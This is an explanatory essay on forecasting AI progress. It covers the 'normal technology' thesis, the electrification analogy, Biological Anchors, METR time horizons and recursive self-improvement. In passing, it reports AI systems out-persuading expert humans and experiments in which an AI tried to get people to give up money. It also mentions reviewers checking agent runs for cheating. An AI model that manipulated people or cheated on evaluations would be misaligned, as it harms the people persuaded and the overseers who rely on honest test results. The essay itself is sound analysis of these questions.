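Faster research shortens only part of the time a technology takes to come into use. If research takes r years and everything after it takes e years, making research s times faster reduces the total from r + e to r/s + e. A hypothetical medicine might need two years in the laboratory and eight years of trials, approval and retraining. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 8.2, and even infinitely fast research would only reduce it to eight.

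Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They accept that it might bring unbounded speed-ups in methods, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. But an AI that redesigns itself would still need permission to run a clinical trial, and would still have to persuade a hospital to reorganise its wards. Some readers came round to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed, because their forecast of slow impacts does not depend on capabilities stalling.

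The calculation's weak point is that it holds e fixed. A capable AI might design shorter trials, draft the application for approval and train the staff. New firms might also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slower to adopt it. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, identifies a further assumption, that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also offers a counter-argument, that an AI which became extremely good at programming might develop general skills along the way, and so advance in other fields without much feedback from them.

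Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that their conclusion survives self-improvement. If the external limits hold however good the AI is, recursive self-improvement should not make the thesis much more likely to be wrong.

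The thesis is also more convincing about economic benefits than about harm. A hospital needs approval, insurance and willing staff before it can use a new system, but a criminal can use one to break into the hospital's network without any of these. The essay leaves out military AI, which it says involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. The guide accepts that a reader can agree with its economic argument but reject its safety argument, which rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment.

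### Electric motors and the factories that had to change

The economist Paul David made the historical case for this view. In 1987 Robert Solow, another economist, had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

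The way factories distributed power helps explain the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in parallel rows. The whole network turned all day even if workers were using only a few machines, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

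Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years afterwards they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Engineers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Later each machine had its own motor, so it no longer had to stand where the shafts ran. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the eventual gains to owners using this freedom to redesign factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and supervised people.

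The productivity figures fit this account. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78 per cent of the power for driving machinery. Figures that Devine reproduces imply that manufacturing output per hour of labour rose by 28 per cent between 1899 and 1919 and by 72 per cent over the next decade. Output per unit of capital fell by 30 per cent in the first period and rose by 52 per cent in the second. Productivity growth accelerated in almost every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. However, labour markets and management also changed in the 1920s, so the acceleration can't be attributed entirely to electric motors.

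David (1989) warned that his comparison between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if taken very literally. A factory owner who adopted unit motors had to abandon working shafts and perhaps a working building, and some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s. A firm, by contrast, can subscribe to an AI service today and cancel it next month. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment is new. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often spent years learning about them at work or at a friend's house while prices fell, but people now have to decide about each new AI capability as soon as it appears. The guide suggests that this speeds up diffusion only slightly but makes it feel dramatically faster.

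Another problem with the analogy is that early motors were not very good. Before 1885 most had less than one horsepower. In 1891 steam was still generally cheaper for plants that used a lot of power, and the young electricity companies often could not supply enough current. So part of the forty-year delay was a wait for better and cheaper technology, and only the rest is evidence about institutions. If AI improves much faster than motors did, the wait for better technology will be shorter. It is hard to say how much of the forty years was due to that wait, and the strength of the analogy depends a good deal on the answer.

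David later developed the argument into a general account of why such transitions take decades. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) lists the things that have to change together, including buildings, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind. Nothing guarantees a good outcome, David adds, because firms may spend heavily on approaches that they later abandon. He also considers two other explanations for the missing productivity gains, that the statistics were mismeasuring the economy and that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Disappointing figures were compatible with all three explanations, and the same will be true of AI. If productivity has barely moved by 2030, that will fit the expectations of Narayanan and Kapoor as well as those of people who think AI is mostly hype.

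### AI as a new kind of institution

In the story of electrification, institutions mainly delay change. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give them a larger role. Their May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as *social technologies*, systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell complains that the existing debate is about how soon AI will have widespread consequences and whether they will include a superintelligence with its own agenda. He wants to ask instead how AI is reshaping society.

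Large societies are too complicated for anyone to grasp in detail, so social technologies work with simplified summaries, which Farrell and Shalizi call *coarse-grainings*. A price summarizes what it takes to produce something, a census category summarizes many different lives, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. Each leaves out information, and the omissions can make some people richer at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade. Farmers could tell they were losing money but struggled to explain how the system cheated them.

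Farrell and Shalizi use this to criticise the idea that AGI will replace civil servants with software agents that do exactly what leaders want. Much of officials' work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. A more capable optimiser does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

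People also adapt to whatever system is judging them. Senior officials in China have used economic growth to assess provincial administrators, who learned to manipulate the figures. If Beijing instead used a language model to assess them from internal documents, the administrators would start having documents written with the model in mind, and their superiors would look for ways to detect this. Farrell and Shalizi think that AI might eventually strengthen central control, but that the outcome depends on details of the technology and of people's reactions that nobody can work out in advance.

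This argument is about predictability and does not require change to be slow. Farrell and Shalizi think very large transformations may already be under way in forms that are hard to describe. Even a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2035 would leave open what happens to governments that use it.

Farrell and Shalizi are less convincing on how well AI will perform inside institutions. Their main technical claim is that any statistical model achieves good average performance by accepting mistakes in rare cases, and so will handle unusual people and new problems badly. But overworked officials also mishandle unusual cases, and adoption depends on whether the models do worse than the officials. Farrell and Shalizi cite Alkhatib and Bernstein's 2019 comparison, in which officials use a strange case to refine their understanding of a policy while an algorithm applies the boundary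 it learned in training. They extend this to language models, and to forms of AI not yet invented, by reasoning from how statistical models work rather than from measurements, which would be better evidence.

Forecasts can also affect decisions before anyone knows whether they are right. Soon after Donald Trump won a second term, one of the two asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it did not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

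### Why they will not write dated scenarios

The *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to predict, and the guide explains that this sort of forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within [the *AI 2027* team's] worldview".

Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to date events follows from their view of what causes them. If capability drives events, a forecaster who can date the capabilities can also date the events. But Narayanan and Kapoor, like scenario planners, think the pace depends on decisions not yet made, so an account of what happens in March 2035 would be mostly invention. Scenario planners write several futures, while Narayanan and Kapoor sketch a single undated one, in which AI is far more advanced and a growing share of human work consists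 of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They do not try to see further. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity.

They still make forecasts, though. "Decades" is a loose forecast, and the remark about 2027 is a forecast too. The essay describes its picture as the authors' median outcome but declines to assign any probabilities, even though a median requires them. Farrell and Shalizi also disclaim prediction, then offer a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear.

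Critics in the other camp regard the missing scenarios as a defect, and there is a real risk that the thesis is unfalsifiable. According to the guide, a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, and many readers who share its causal picture find it almost tautological. The meaning of "normal" is also very broad. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. If that counts as normal, it is hard to think of a capability that would not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

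Some of this criticism is unfair. The claim that impacts take decades would be hard to defend if productivity growth jumped across most industries within five years, or if hospitals and courts handed consequential decisions to new models within months of release. Narayanan and Kapoor have also joined efforts with people who hold the rival view to agree on indicators, and they plan to turn their own project for evaluating AI agents into an early warning system. But evidence on whether impacts take decades arrives slowly, and governments have to act sooner.

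### Two predictions that could fail

The essay makes two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, that can be tested without waiting decades. They are based on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people owe their power more to tools and knowledge than to biology, and that any comparison of humans with AI should count people who use AI as humans. Machines easily beat us at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but most important tasks do not, and in some, chance limits how well anyone can do. Narayanan and Kapoor call this limit "irreducible error" and believe that humans are already close to it in forecasting and persuasion.

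They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah did not select for skill in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to expect humans to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this missed their point, since they were talking about trained people with data and software. Better polling or training can improve forecasts, and AI itself may help, but they deny that large amounts of extra computation give a machine a decisive advantage over a skilled team with simple tools.

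An AI system has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site. The win shows that machines can compete with serious human forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction. The result counts against it only to the extent that the questions were geopolitical and the human entrants included trained teams with software. The margin of victory also matters, because if the best humans and machines are all near the limit of accuracy, they will finish close together and luck will decide who comes first. An AI competing with nine equally skilled people would win about one season in ten. A run of wins by a wide margin would be much harder to attribute to luck.

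The result on persuasion is more damaging. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A nearly threefold advantage over trained professionals is difficult to reconcile with the idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit.

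The donation result still does not settle the prediction as written. Giving money to charity costs the donor something, but people do it willingly every day and may be glad they did. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection before the result, in a 2025 essay that discussed earlier experiments in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that such tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Discounting donations now is therefore consistent with their earlier position.

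The essay does qualify its prediction, however, by saying it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as poor calibration in forecasting (stating probabilities that do not match how often things happen) or limited patience in persuasion. An AI might win an argument because it never tires. Calling the human limitation minor would let the prediction stand, but it would not help the person arguing with the AI, and an AI could easily be that patient with millions of people at once.

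To test this directly, researchers would have to try to talk people into seriously harming their own interests, which would be unethical. Better evidence may have to come from fraud investigations, if the police can compare how much victims lose to human swindlers and to automated ones.

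## Forecasting from trends in computing power

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters who start from compute think they can predict when at least some future developments will happen. They consider compute the most important input, and anyone can measure it. It has grown fairly steadily for many years, and systems that got more of it have generally been more capable.

Sarma and colleagues complain that compute-based models lack independent validation, but they think the inputs are informative. The economics of hardware determine how fast compute gets cheaper, the investors who pay for it will lose money if they are wrong, and performance has risen fairly regularly with compute. Companies also plan data centres in advance, so forecasters can anticipate some of the growth. Someone with only an intuition about when human-level AI will arrive has no comparable evidence to check it against.

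### From compute to ability

*Scaling laws* link compute to performance. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute. In its simplest form the relationship is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining loss by about 11 per cent. A company can therefore predict the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

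Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. OpenAI has published a graph of its models' *perplexity*, which is another way of expressing loss. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from *post-training*, the further training that follows text prediction, and from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Text prediction then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, remarked of the same graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

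The graph may exaggerate the flat stretch. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, which affects the score, and it admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Besides a scaling law, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much compute is enough for human-level AI, and forecasters have usually based that estimate on the brain.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the S-curve

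In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. He estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the hardware trend to find when a computer could match it. His estimate covers the compute needed to run something like a brain but not the compute needed to train it, which is far greater.

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, still thinks Moravec did well. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* compares Moravec's forecast with most people's assumption that human-level AI was too remote to think about. If it arrives around 2030, Moravec's forecast will have been ten to twenty years too early. That is a large error for anyone who planned around his dates, but smaller than the error of ruling the technology out for a century.

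Ray Kurzweil extended the approach from hardware to many other trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted transistor counts, the spread of the internet and American GDP on logarithmic scales, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and projected a Singularity around 2045. He argued that many of these trends were nearing a "knee", after which growth would seem explosive. In a journal review of the book, the physicist Theodore Modis replied that exponential curves have no knee. The point where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the vertical scale.

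Modis's main objection was that exponential growth in the real world always turns out to be the first part of an *S-curve*, which rises steeply and then levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he used the standard formula for such a curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula gives almost the same values as the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)), so a forecaster can't tell them apart. Modis thought most people would notice the difference once the exponential was 15 per cent higher, which happens when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the current level. American oil production, which looked exponential for most of a century, was at 7 per cent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, so the ceiling was about 14 times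 the level at that time. Modis concluded that the trends Kurzweil relied on could grow to perhaps 7 to 14 times their current levels, which would not be enough for a Singularity.

The lower figure is a minimum. If no bend is visible, growth may have reached 13 per cent of its ceiling or only a millionth of a per cent. To get a maximum, Modis assumed that nothing below about 10 per cent of its final size can seriously affect society, by analogy with a seedling still small enough for a rabbit to eat. Compute shows how badly this analogy can fail. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. A forecaster who had taken this as the knee would have expected a ceiling of at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ three years later.

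Kurzweil accepted that every exponential trend ends, but thought the important ones would end only after the Singularity. He also argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis answered that the whole chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. They therefore disagreed mainly about where the ceiling is, which is very hard to estimate from early data. Modis's own attempts to estimate ceilings had mixed results. A curve he fitted to data up to 1988 correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at just over 2 per cent of American deaths. But he put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent of Americans, not much above 67 per cent of people in the EU, and a third of everyone else within ten years. More than nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, as do well over half of people elsewhere.

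### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called *Biological Anchors*, estimated the compute needed for training, which Moravec's method had left out. Karnofsky summarises her question in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*: how much would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when will someone be able to afford it?

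Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take. A model learns by trial and error, so the total is roughly the compute it uses per second, times the length of each attempt in seconds, times the number of attempts. Suppose a brain-sized model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ attempts. If each attempt lasts one second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If each lasts a day, because the model has to see how a day's work turned out, the total is about 10³³. If each lasts a year, it is about 3 × 10³⁵. Cotra did not know which length was right, so she used several, and each gave a different *anchor*, or estimate of the compute required.

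Other anchors came more directly from biology. The largest was the total computation done by the brains of all the animals that ever lived, on the theory that evolution took that much to produce human intelligence. It comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it from nematode worms.

Cotra then weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 per cent chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough, 50 per cent that it takes 10³³, and 30 per cent that it takes 10³⁶. The forecaster's probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI jumps from 20 to 70 per cent in the year when a project can first afford 10³³ FLOP, so that year is the median. Cotra spread each anchor over a range, so her probability rises gradually.

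The last step was to project what developers could afford. Their physical compute is the amount they are willing to spend times the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Multiplying this by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*, which lets forecasters treat a better algorithm as though it were a bigger computer. If spending grows 1.4-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold, effective compute grows by 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4-fold a year.

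Suppose human-level AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's range. That is twelve orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ FLOP of 2020. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. This is about 32 years at 2.4 times a year, which gives 2052, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year, which gives 2032. Cotra's published median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

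### The mistake about algorithms

Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, by which time the debate had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander thought Cotra had been right about nearly everything people criticised at the time, including that progress would come from enormous data centres and that researchers could express better algorithms as a multiple of compute. To find out why Cotra's date now looked so late, he used a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model.

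The biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but Epoch measured about 200 per cent, which is a tripling every year.

Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on estimating algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is a 68 per cent gain in efficiency each year. She reduced this rate because large groups of researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI, which might also require advances on several separate problems.

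Cotra's caution was reasonable, but it pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy, unlike building the best language model in the world. If she had kept the 68 per cent, the calculation above would have given about 2044.

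Alexander writes that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this seems to be a mistake. The growth rates they assumed multiply to about 2.4, and 3.6 is the figure he gives for Epoch's measurement of growth in physical compute alone. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would also have put human-level AI in about 2042, well before Cotra's median.

The correction somewhat weakens Alexander's explanation that the forecasters came close on spending and prices and that algorithms ruined the forecast. Their smaller errors on spending and prices, together with their decision to ignore the growing length of training runs, added up to an error almost as large as the one on algorithms. Taking algorithmic progress out of growth of 2.4 times a year leaves about 1.85 times for physical compute, roughly half of Epoch's 3.6. Correcting only the algorithms would have moved Cotra's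 date to about 2036, and correcting only physical compute would have moved it to about 2038.

Alexander also reports that with Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, and he takes this as encouraging for forecasters. Faster growth accounts for only about half of the change in the model's date, since on its own it moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of 2024 could already automate between 1 and 10 per cent of AI research tasks, and so cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That judgement is much closer to an opinion than a measurement. The new date matches what many people in the field now expect, but they may be wrong too, and nobody can check either forecast until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes without it.

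### Were the anchors any use?

Yudkowsky thought the anchors measured the wrong thing, because evolution, brains and artificial networks use computation in different ways, and the amount one needed is a poor guide to the amount another will need. He also doubted that existing methods could reach human-level AI. If developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain, he thought its performance would level off around what people would expect of a GPT-4. He expected human-level AI to come from some new approach, which Cotra's parameters might not even describe.

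Karnofsky replied that the report gives a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Once developers can afford an expensive method that works, someone will probably have built it by that method or a cheaper one, so a new approach could only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same point, but she treated her result as a central estimate because other problems, such as a shortage of suitable training data, could cause delays.

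The argument works only if the compute-intensive route leads to human-level AI, which Karnofsky thought likely and Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with descendants of the same methods, which favours Karnofsky's view. But OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from reasoning models and post-training. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky meant. Someone could reasonably disagree, because reasoning models let developers get better results by using more compute to answer a question, and Cotra's model included only training compute.

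An upper limit cannot show how *early* AI might arrive, but Karnofsky used the model to argue about that too. He put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He also said he would have little sympathy for anyone who gave more than 50 per cent by 2036, partly because the compute for tasks with long attempts would still be out of reach. This claim about the earliest likely date depended on the growth rate that Cotra had underestimated.

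Yudkowsky also complained that a median of 2050 was suspiciously familiar. According to a half-joking rule called Platt's law, forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, a habit Vinge had tried to avoid by committing to a range of dates. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that if AI does arrive around mid-century, everyone who said "a few decades" in recent decades will have been about right.

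The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's many pages of analysis rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough growth in hardware, developers will eventually be able to afford all the computing they need. He mentioned almost in passing that Cotra had also based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thought he was wrong to make Moore's law the main issue but right that one or two weak numbers could determine the whole result, a problem that any complicated forecast can have.

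The arithmetic supports Nostalgebraist's general point. If an anchor is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about 2.6 years when effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, and by about one year when it grows 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate moved the date by twenty years. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that learns from attempts lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast. So the strange biological comparisons that attracted most of the criticism mattered much less than the report's estimate of the growth rate.

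Cotra let readers change her assumptions, but her published distribution gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explained that it was overconfident because she had used fixed values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If she had allowed algorithms to improve by anything from 30 to 200 per cent a year, the early dates would have looked much more likely.

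### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters use biological anchors to guess how capable a model will be when developers use a given amount of compute. Since 2025 they have also been able to extrapolate a direct measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) seemed to fail more because they could not string enough steps together than because they lacked a skill.

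A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
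2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent has cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1, a model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore half an hour.

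A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's reliability also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the project.

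The growth rate depends on the period. METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks, and the recent trend looked much steeper:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
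| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth, and later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been near four months. The choice of rate still matters a great deal, because a 16-hour horizon would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, in two years at the slowest rate in the table and in ten months at the fastest.

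Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring task difficulty by human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached about an hour in early 2025. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, and that growth was in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

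### Compute and the horizon

If compute drives the horizon, the horizon should slow down when compute does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple model of the connection. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute E of their own:

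dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For A to grow at a steady rate, this ratio must stay constant, so A must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies increase compute for training and for experiments at the same rate g, effective compute grows at g × (1 + λ/β). Halving g would therefore eventually halve the rate of algorithmic progress. If the horizon rises as a power of effective compute, its growth rate would halve too.

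This is a good reason not to treat algorithms as a separate source of progress that would continue if spending slowed. The evidence for it is weaker. The paper compares the model with OpenAI's compute and time horizons from 2018 to 2025, when both grew roughly exponentially, so they would look closely related whether or not one caused the other.

The recent fast growth could also end while total compute keeps rising. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that estimates growth at about tenfold a year, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the compute they use for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. They could multiply this compute quickly because they started with very little, but they will have to slow down once it takes up a sizeable share of their budgets.

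### Beyond sixteen hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. The problem is that there are too few long tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent is longer than most of the tasks tested. If a suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success or one faulty task could change the estimated horizon a lot.

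Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a person. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

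In Epoch AI's analysis of recent progress, the three measures that showed acceleration were similarly concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's original tasks share these features, so forecasters who extrapolate from them may be projecting the rate of progress on the kind of work where AI is improving fastest.

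Companies' internal records suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Five months earlier, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours on its own suite. Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

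The size of the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work matters less to a forecaster than whether the gap is growing. If horizons on real work were always an eighth as long as on METR's tasks, real work would lag by three doublings, or one year at four months per doubling. If they grow more slowly, the lag gets longer every year. OpenAI's figures are mixed evidence on this. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 per cent between March and October. By October they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than the March agents had achieved on tasks half as long. At that low level of reliability, the horizon therefore at least doubled in seven months. At 80 per cent reliability, which matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, Naam finds much slower growth than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

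A different finding from November suggests that compute may be becoming a less complete guide to AI progress. After an eleven-week investigation of research at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. A forecast that only extended the trend in training compute would have missed the acceleration.

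## Forecasting from AI that speeds up AI research

If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, forecasters can't simply extend the old trend. Human researchers produced that trend, and companies can only hire and train them so fast. When AI does part of their work, better AI speeds up the research that leads to the next AI, so the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. How far progress rises above the old trend depends on how strong this feedback is.

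People often argue about the loop without agreeing on what counts as one. In a July note, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR, 2026) found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean research without humans or faster-than-exponential growth. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more people or chips.

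### The returns to research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out how quickly research gets harder. Economists include this in the same equation that described algorithmic progress above, with all research effort, R, in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

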